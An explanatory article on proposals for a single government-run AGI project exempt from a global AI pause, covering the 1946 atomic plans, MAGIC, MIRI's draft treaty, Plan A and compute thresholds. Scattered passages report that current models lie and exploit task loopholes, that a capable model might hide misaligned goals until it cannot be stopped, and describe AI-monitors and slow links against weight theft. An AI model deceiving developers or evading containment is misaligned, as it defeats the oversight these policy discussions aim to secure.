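# A single government-run AGI project under a global pause on AI development

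## What a single public AGI project under a pause would be

A single public AGI project under a pause is a proposal for governing advanced artificial intelligence. The pause would be a worldwide ban on building AI systems above a set level. Governments would exempt only one programme, the exclusive project, which would be under public control, closely monitored and heavily secured. Supporters expect the ban to end the race among companies and states, and they want the exemption so that work on safe advanced AI can continue with no competitor close behind. No government has adopted the scheme. Its best-known versions date from 2023, but its central idea, that one authority should own a dangerous technology outright instead of inspecting how others use it, goes back to American plans for atomic energy in 1946.

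### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. In a 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote that the term usually refers to a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task humans can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" better describes superintelligence. Anyone drafting a charter for an exclusive project has to distinguish the two, because permission to build AGI would cover very different machines from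 permission to build superintelligence.

Developers make a modern AI model by passing large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the output. This computation is called a training run, and the final numbers are the model's weights. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having to repeat the training.

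Engineers measure the compute (computing power) used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Hogarth reported in 2023 that the compute behind AI models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Proposals for a pause usually state their limit in FLOP because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres, which outsiders can find and count. Any such limit weakens over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

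Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Hogarth called it an essentially unsolved problem because engineers grow these systems more than they program them, and cannot demonstrate in advance how a larger one will behave. The problem is still unsolved, and it is the main reason anyone proposes a pause that includes a protected research programme.

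### The atomic plans of 1946

After the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. In early 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan to prevent one. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led the group. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed that March, largely followed the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

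A reactor that supplies power can also produce plutonium, which can be used in another reactor or in a bomb. If nations could lawfully run such reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each operator meant to do with the plutonium. The consultants concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security on those terms, especially among rivals with a motive to cheat. They therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities out of national hands. Once a single international agency held the only legal right to mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

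The consultants also favoured ownership because they thought an agency with only police duties would soon fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers. It would not attract or keep good scientists either. They concluded that the agency had to develop the technology as well as guard it, and they assigned it even the research on atomic explosives.

The agency, which the consultants called the Atomic Development Authority, would have owned or leased the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, done all the mining, and owned the refineries and stockpiles. It would also have taken over the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium isotopes, including the American installations at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Nations and private bodies could have kept less dangerous work under licence: small research reactors, the production of radioactive isotopes and, after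 some years, power stations. For these the Authority would have leased out "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed was unfit for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, points out that such denaturing is not technically possible. The boundary between safe and dangerous work therefore rested partly on an error. The consultants also wanted the Authority's plants spread across countries in a strategic balance, so that no state would gain an advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

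The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its exclusive right to research on explosives. It left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Baruch's main addition was a demand for swift and certain penalties, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to block on a violator's behalf. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

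Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss control, with the veto intact. The United States refused to disarm before controls worked, since it was demobilising its conventional forces and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union objected to starting with Baruch's survey of raw materials, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the Americans gave up very little. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the whole plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they failed because of the prospect of a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

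Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on papers from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined and say that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also caution against relying on the outcome of a single case. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against the plan's design and somewhat better evidence about timing, because the offer came from a state that already had the weapon and went to a rival already building one.

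The essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) gives a less forgiving reading of the episode and applies it to superintelligence. It suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Consistent with this, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, a much weaker body that inspects nuclear work in national hands. The consultants had thought inspection alone would be insufficient.

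### Hogarth's island and MAGIC

Hogarth applied the idea of a single permitted builder to AI in April 2023. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and he objected that a handful of private companies were making decisions for everyone without democratic oversight. Under his "island" proposal, experts who want to build God-like AI could do so only inside one highly secure facility, physically separated from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal. Nothing could leave the island for commercial use until its builders had proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of such research.

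Hogarth's newspaper essay described an island but gave no charter for it. Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cited Hogarth among those calling for international governance and proposed an institution with four features.

The first is exclusivity. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before. The case for a monopoly resembles the one Lilienthal's group made. The argument is that auditing a system after it is built, as some governance proposals would do, is too late if its abilities may grow quickly during training. On this view, oversight has to begin before anyone builds the system, and only a central facility allows close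 enough oversight.

MAGIC would also focus on safety to a degree unusual for a laboratory. Its staff would begin by reproducing abilities that already exist, at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in a form whose safety they could prove. They would move to more capable systems only after succeeding, and would otherwise stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there was little evidence for such safer designs and that the designs would lose to ordinary ones in open competition. This second feature therefore depends on the first, because a slow and cautious developer survives only if the law holds everyone else back.

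The remaining features are security comparable to that of nuclear weapons systems and collective support. A treaty would establish the consortium. The United States and China might champion it with an initial coalition, but they would have to commit early to admitting every other country. Members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to come first from narrow scientific tools, such as those for medicine, and only later from general-purpose systems. They accept that wide access to the research would endanger security, so they suggest broad membership in the moratorium but limited participation in the most advanced work.

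The paper acknowledges that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, or what laws and rules would enforce it. It only sketches how one might begin, with the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development imposing national moratoriums that lead to a treaty. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario, not the only solution. Its precedents also deserve some caution. The main one is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry had a substitute for those chemicals, while MAGIC's staff would still have to invent theirs.

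### Three proposals that resemble it

People often call any large government AI effort a "Manhattan Project for AI", whether it is meant to win a race to AGI or to be the only project allowed under a pause. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission meant systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and that it wanted the Pentagon involved in giving the project priority. Axios (2025) reported that there was broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and that neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation. Such a programme would be government-run and secret, and it might employ the same people as an exclusive project,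 but it would not bind anyone else. A rival government could respond only by speeding up, whereas an exclusive project makes sense only if rivals have agreed to stop.

A full halt would impose the same ban but exempt no project from it. In March 2023 more than 1,800 people, including Hogarth, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Others have since argued for an indefinite limit on the computation used in any training run. Gromyko's treaty was the atomic equivalent, since it called for a prohibition without an authority to own and develop the technology. A full halt avoids the danger that the exempt project itself causes the disaster, but it also rules out any safety research that requires studying more powerful systems.

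Regulation of private companies keeps several builders and places them under licences, audits or safety standards. Medicines are regulated this way. Firms develop a drug, and a public agency decides whether they may sell it. The weakness, which Lilienthal's group would have recognised, is that inspectors must judge whether firms racing each other are carrying out a lawful activity in a lawful way. The two approaches overlap, because a pause with an exclusive project would still leave most of the industry working below the limit, under ordinary regulation.

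### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the scheme comes from 1946, so objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons apply directly to it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She discusses three dimensions that analysts have neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command and control, an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. But a launch kills directly, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously at scale. Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that people can use and improve. She keeps one part of the analogy, the warning against giving single individuals enormous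 responsibility.

Her point about release is a stronger objection to comparing today's companies to nuclear arsenals than to comparing an exclusive project to one, since such a project would hold its models back by design. The part of the argument she accepts is a bigger problem for the scheme's supporters, because a monopoly would replace several powerful executives with one institution, and perhaps one person at its head.

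AI also differs from nuclear technology in more basic ways. Lilienthal's group thought atomic energy could be controlled because it required uranium. If a common material had worked instead, they wrote, protection would have been vastly more difficult. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but they have countless lawful uses, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms could make compute a poor guide to a model's power. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments controlled early nuclear technology while private firms lead in AI, that AI is already a major economic technology deployed around the world, and that the accident risks of a complex adaptive system are harder to manage. They also note that expanding a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious plateau of that kind, so states may always be tempted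 to break out of an agreement.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies for AI altogether. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people compare AI to the nuclear arms race partly because they know the world survived it, and that this comfort misleads them.

Two of the 1946 arguments still apply to AI because neither depends on the physics. The first is that when only one body may legally do something, anyone else who does it has broken the rule, and nobody has to prove a motive. This applies to giant training runs as it did to uranium mines, as long as the runs remain large enough to detect. The second is that inspectors need to do their own research to stay knowledgeable. This argument is, if anything, stronger for AI, where methods change within months and an inspectorate that did no research would soon fall out of date. The 1946 dispute over sequence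 is also a warning for AI. Any state that leads will want controls in place before it gives up its lead, and any state that trails will suspect that the controls are meant to preserve that lead.

### The position in December 2026

Private companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Whether to slow AI development is now openly debated in politics. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin traced the alarm to a series of incidents and to researchers' warnings about AI that improves itself, but thought a slowdown unlikely because of the companies' competing incentives. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) saw a wider problem,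 which is that institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology.

The old suspicion about motives has returned with the debate. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts believe Americans on both sides of the argument want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Molotov said much the same of Baruch. Before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that month, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts doubted either leader wanted a slowdown. Axios reported that September that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel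 for reporting AI incidents after the summit.

American AI policy relies for now on voluntary commitments, which President Trump and leading companies signed on September 29, 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not superintelligence in the usual sense, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord leaves competing companies to build advanced AI, and no state has created an exclusive AGI project, alone or with others.

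## Deciding whether the pause should have an exception

A government that wants a pause must decide whether the ban will apply to its own scientists. Supporters of an exemption for one public project make four main arguments. Safety researchers may need models more advanced than the ban allows, and a pause needs some way to end. A sole builder would also have no rivals to race, and inspectors could watch it closely during training. But a full halt would end the race just as well, and it would leave no dangerous training run to inspect. The last two arguments therefore show only that one builder may be safer than several. The choice between an exemption and a full halt depends on whether safety research needs the more advanced models and whether the project is needed to end the pause.

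### The case for an exemption

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that humans alone can solve alignment in the time a pause is likely to last. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said a decade would probably be too short. He found it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish the job in a few years. Nobody could create those AI researchers under a full halt. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that the AI researchers are already aligned, when aligning them is a large part of the problem.

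In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) also sees value in doing safety research with advanced models, but he is considering what cautious companies should do if governments fail to agree on a pause. He would have them save their lead over reckless rivals until the last moment, so that they could do alignment research with models on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous and thinks a global pause offers better odds.

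Supporters of a full halt answer that researchers have plenty to do with existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted an agreement for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that developers have not solved the much easier problems of current models. Users can still trick these models into giving forbidden answers, and the models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. The draft would leave existing models in use, so safety research could continue when a pause began. The answer is less convincing for later years, because Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. They see this as a reason not to build such systems, since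 humanity might not recover from a failure, while supporters of an exemption see it as a reason to have a single team build them slowly.

The argument about a way out starts with the possibility that a pause will not last. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander gives several reasons to finish the necessary work within a decade or two. One is that agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss some hardware. Kokotajlo's group estimates that a cheating state could hide about 1.5% of existing chips and would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them. Training also gets cheaper over time, and once a university's computers can produce a dangerous model, no government can be sure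 that another is complying. Alexander adds that delay is itself risky, because advanced AI might help prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

Alexander's treaty examples are selective and omit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. Cheaper training is the more serious problem for a permanent halt, because it would weaken inspections even if every government kept to the agreement.

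However, ending the pause does not have to depend on an exempt AI project. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists several conditions under which AI development could resume after a halt: progress in alignment, working lie detectors, human uploads (digital copies of human minds) or enhanced human intelligence. Scientists could pursue uploads or enhancement without training a frontier model, although neither is close.

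The other two arguments concern how a sole builder would behave. Kokotajlo expects developers building superintelligence to stop several times, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. He compares the expense to that of fitting seat belts and airbags in a car, and he thinks nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. An exclusive project could accept such delays more easily than a company with competitors, at least until its sponsors grew impatient or began to worry about hidden projects elsewhere.

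A single project would also be easier and cheaper to supervise because inspectors would have fewer sites to staff. Oversight could begin during training, as MAGIC's designers wanted, with inspectors periodically testing saved copies of the model and stopping the computation if its abilities jump. If testing begins only after training, the finished weights already exist, and someone may steal them. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also wants oversight during training and warns against relying fully on model evaluations, but it would have an international agency approve large runs one by one rather than reserve them for one builder.

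Supervision during training can miss hidden failures, whoever builds the model. Kokotajlo warns that a capable model might recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to. Tests during training are better at revealing a model's capabilities than how it would behave once nobody could stop it.

### The case against

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that the danger comes from the system, whoever builds it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither can a public laboratory, and guards and fences will not help once the system can outwit the guards. Scher and colleagues agree. They list a joint global project among the responses others have proposed, but reject it in favour of a halt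 because "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators".

Supporters can reply that an exempt project need not attempt work it cannot control. MAGIC's staff, for example, would have to stop whenever they could not prove their work safe. This answers the objection in principle, but safety would then depend on an institution founded to build AI following a rule to stop building it, despite pressure from its staff and concern for its budget and reputation.

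The position of the legal limit causes a different problem. If governments set the limit so low that training runs somewhat above it are clearly safe, every state has a good reason to demand exemptions for its own important projects. If they set it where danger may begin, crossing it is as unsafe for the exempt project as for anyone else. The best reply is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues recommend a cautious limit for that reason, so there is probably a band above the limit in which careful work would be fairly safe. An exempt project could explore that band in small steps, but it would have no reliable way of knowing where the band ended.

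An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend. A government will find it much harder to persuade its citizens and rivals that a technology is too dangerous to build if its own laboratory is exempt, and rivals would immediately repeat Molotov's complaint about the Baruch Plan. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, hope for a global prohibition rests on the shared interest of all states, none of which gains if any actor builds a technology nobody can control. That appeal is weaker if some states are building the technology together. Joint ownership would soften the complaint only for the governments that got a share.

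Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the opposite objection. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. Ball asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He concluded, the Marketing AI Institute reported, that such a ban implied a "sanctioned venue" where a consortium of governments would build it. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because governments already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence.

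Ball's argument is awkward for both camps because it suggests that a conditional ban leads to an exempt project, whether or not its supporters want one, and that the result would be worse than having no ban. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the replies. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Another participant replied that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can demonstrate safety before they build. thezvi doubted that anyone could strictly prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic standard was an acceptable level of risk.

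Ball is right that somebody must do the research before the condition can be met, but this doesn't mean one institution must do all of it. Many laboratories could work below the limit, or several could exceed it together under common rules.

The fear of giving governments too much power applies more to an exempt project than to a halt. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?" by arguing that states already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that one more ban changes little. That is a fair defence of a ban without exceptions, but an exempt project would also give the governments in charge a capability that nobody else was allowed to have.

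### What a single builder does to the odds

A calculation shows when allowing only one project reduces danger. If each attempt to build an advanced model carries a chance *p* of disaster, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Risk per attempt | Chance of at least one disaster |
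|---|---|---|---|
| Five projects, one model each | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| One project, one model | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| One project, five models in succession | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| One project, five models in succession, with safer steps | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Five projects, five models each | 25 | 10% | 93% |

Replacing five projects with one would cut the risk from 41% to 10% if each project built only one model. But a project that works up to AGI in stages, as MAGIC would, builds several, and five models at 10% each bring the total back to 41%. Exclusivity helps only if it reduces the number of dangerous models or the risk from each one. It might well do both. If five competing companies each built five models too, their 25 models would be far riskier than the single project's five. A project without rivals could also spend longer on each model, and if that lowered the risk per model to 2%, building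 five would be about as safe as building one at 10%.

The calculation favors the single project in one respect, because it assumes that failures are independent. Companies use similar methods, so they may share the same undetected flaw. The more risk the projects share, the less a government reduces the total by closing four of the five. If half of each project's 10% risk comes from a flaw common to all of them, five projects have a combined risk of about 27.5%. If they share all of the risk, the combined risk is only 10%, the same as for one project.

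The table also omits the danger of waiting, which affects the choice between an exempt project and a full halt. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse brings back a five-company race with a 41% chance of disaster, then a halt that needs thirty years before a perfectly safe restart has a total risk of about 32%. An exclusive project that finishes in ten years would have a total risk of about 22% if its own work has a 10% chance of disaster, and 41% if that chance is 41%. On these assumptions, the exemption is safer than the halt as long as the project's own risk stays below about 26%.

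With a sturdier agreement that has only a 1% chance of collapsing each year, that threshold falls to about 7%. People who expect the treaty to fail soon can therefore accept a fairly risky project, while people who trust it should demand a very safe one or none at all. Different expectations about how long a treaty would last could explain much of the disagreement between Alexander and MIRI, even if they agreed about how dangerous the technology is.

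### Opening the project at once or later

A pause could exempt a project from the first day, later, or never. MAGIC would open with the moratorium and have a monopoly from the start. The MIRI draft has no exempt builder at the start. Scher and colleagues would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades, and would stop capabilities from advancing before anyone reaches an AGI that could automate AI research. Once the reasons for such a halt had gone, a public project could still provide a controlled way to resume development.

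*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) described an organisation like MAGIC as a promising way to oversee a moratorium and share the benefits of safe AI, but the draft treaty contained only the cap, with no exempt consortium.

If governments wait, they can see how the safer approach performs at small scale before deciding whether to let anyone go further. MAGIC's first task, building a safer equivalent of GPT-4, may hardly need an exemption any more. Scher and colleagues note that some models near the frontier in 2025 took only four or five times the computation their draft would permit, so researchers could test much of the approach under the same limit as everyone else. If it failed, governments would have avoided creating a powerful institution that had nothing safe to build.

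Delaying the project also has drawbacks. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would merge the leading companies' efforts into one secure and transparent project, and he argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea deserves more serious study. Such a merger is easiest while the companies still have their teams and data centres. After a fifteen-year pause, governments would have to assemble a new workforce, possibly in a hurry because the agreement was failing or training had become cheap. Negotiators could reduce the risk of a rushed start by settling the project's rules in the original treaty and requiring a separate vote to open it.

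### Plan A, the main rival design

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed a way to continue beyond today's models without a monopoly. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the group's recommended policy, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

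Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models, but only in data centres that both the US and Chinese governments could audit. The models' capabilities would be capped, and the two governments would raise the cap together. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. In the mid-2030s, all companies would stop advancing their models at roughly the level of the best human experts, and these systems would then work on alignment. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely.

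Plan A thus addresses the circularity in Kokotajlo's research argument, the need for trustworthy AI researchers before anyone knows how to make them, because developers would not have to trust the AIs fully at first. As Alexander describes the plan, the systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at human level. An exclusive project could use the same precautions, but Plan A has the advantage that the monitoring AIs would not all come from the same organisation.

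Kokotajlo opposes a monopoly whether a company or a government runs it. He fears that a few chief executives, or one president, would control an enormous workforce of AI geniuses while the public had nothing comparable. Open research would let outsiders check which values developers put into their systems and whether they were taking risks. He also expects safety research to go better when everyone can see it. He thinks slow progress and openness would lead to wide access, because companies that are behind could copy what the leaders publish.

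If somebody discovers a method efficient enough to train a dangerous model on modest hardware, Plan A's openness would make that method public and speed up the cheap training that Alexander thinks would make any agreement fail. An exclusive project could at least try to keep the discovery secret.

Having many builders also makes it harder to keep the total risk low. If fifty developers' failures were independent, each developer would have to keep its risk to about 0.2% for the total to stay near 10%. The requirement is less strict if their failures would coincide. Plan A relies on the common ceiling to keep each developer's risk that low.

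The plan would also leave the world with far more computing power. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement failed after years of construction, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. If the agreement broke down, Plan A would therefore have governments destroy the data centres built since it began. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises this spare capacity as "dry tinder". Larsen, one of the plan's authors, acknowledges the criticism and suggests a variant that would restrain AI mainly by limiting compute. An exclusive project would leave fewer companies close enough to the frontier to restart a race quickly, but any government with the project's chips and models on its territory would be tempted to seize them.

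Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that it ends in total catastrophe even if they do. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone but still thinks the alternatives are worse. These are judgements by people who favour the plan, and no one has published a comparable estimate for MAGIC. Larsen says that two other options might compete with Plan A: an international "CERN for AI", with every other project held well behind it, and an indefinite halt. He adds that nobody has publicly worked through the alternatives in nearly as much detail. Until someone does, Plan A's main advantage over an exclusive project is that more of its problems have been examined.

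### Bans without an exemption in 2026

Most political effort in 2026 has gone toward banning AI development, with no mention of an exempt developer. US Senator Bernie Sanders called in early September for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a "permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month, but it has not become law.

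In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill under which "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a review process in place. Companies could then resume advanced work under the regulator's supervision, but the summary gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence.

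The wording sounds universal, but the summary does not mention federal agencies or the armed forces. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so the bill would bind the Pentagon only if its definition of "entity" or another clause included it. The penalties, a "corporate death penalty" and up to twenty years in prison, fit companies and individuals better than government departments. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and nothing in the summary permits it to build one.

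The bill's definition covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. If the bill binds the government, it would outlaw a government AGI project as well as a government superintelligence. If it does not, Congress would have created by omission the exemption that Yudkowsky warned against, without any of the monitoring proposed for MAGIC.

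MIRI's proposed treaty avoids this ambiguity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its first article forbids signatory states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let others in their jurisdiction work towards it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the Commons and Lords had asked Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

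Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 MAGIC proposal with two others, now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In his June essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls international prohibition the only solution and mentions no exempt project. He writes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with MAGIC, a consortium of states that would eventually build it, though he does not withdraw the proposal. He pressed for prohibition again that September in Time, urging governments to act before another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

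His 2023 and 2026 proposals also set different limits. MAGIC's moratorium set its limit in compute, so any public project above that limit needed an exemption. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave a public AGI project lawful without an exemption, provided it stopped before reaching superintelligence, but it would leave private AGI projects lawful too.

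## Setting and enforcing the ban on everyone else

Most of the work in a treaty that exempts one AGI project is binding everyone else. Governments must stop every other company, university and army from doing AI development that only the project is allowed to do. They have to define what is banned, find the chips that could be used for it and monitor how the owners use them. They also have to slow research that would let people do the banned work with fewer chips. The 2023 MAGIC proposal outlines such a system. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is far more detailed. It exempts no project, but a pause with an exclusive project could use most of its rules.

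### Defining the forbidden activity

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two FLOP limits for MAGIC's moratorium. Developers whose training runs reached the lower limit, the Frontier Threshold, would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by their own government. Governments would prohibit by default any run that reached the higher limit, the Horizon Threshold. The paper proposed banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the compute frontier models used in 2023. Miotti's draft treaty of the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and required safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP.

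Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore use compute as well:

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when further training a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

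The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council, which other powers might join later. A technical body would make the daily decisions. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

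Chips can do less work per operation by using shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that such operations count for less. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by using whichever count is higher, the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format. It also lets the technical body authorise some runs above 10²⁴ operations, for example for safety evaluations or medical technology, subject to a veto by either government. That clause might also permit an exclusive project, although it was meant for activities already judged safe. A treaty that intends to create such a project should name it and state its limits separately.

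### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes need for a prohibited run, and when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered them. The column for 10²⁶ FLOP extends their calculations.

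| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

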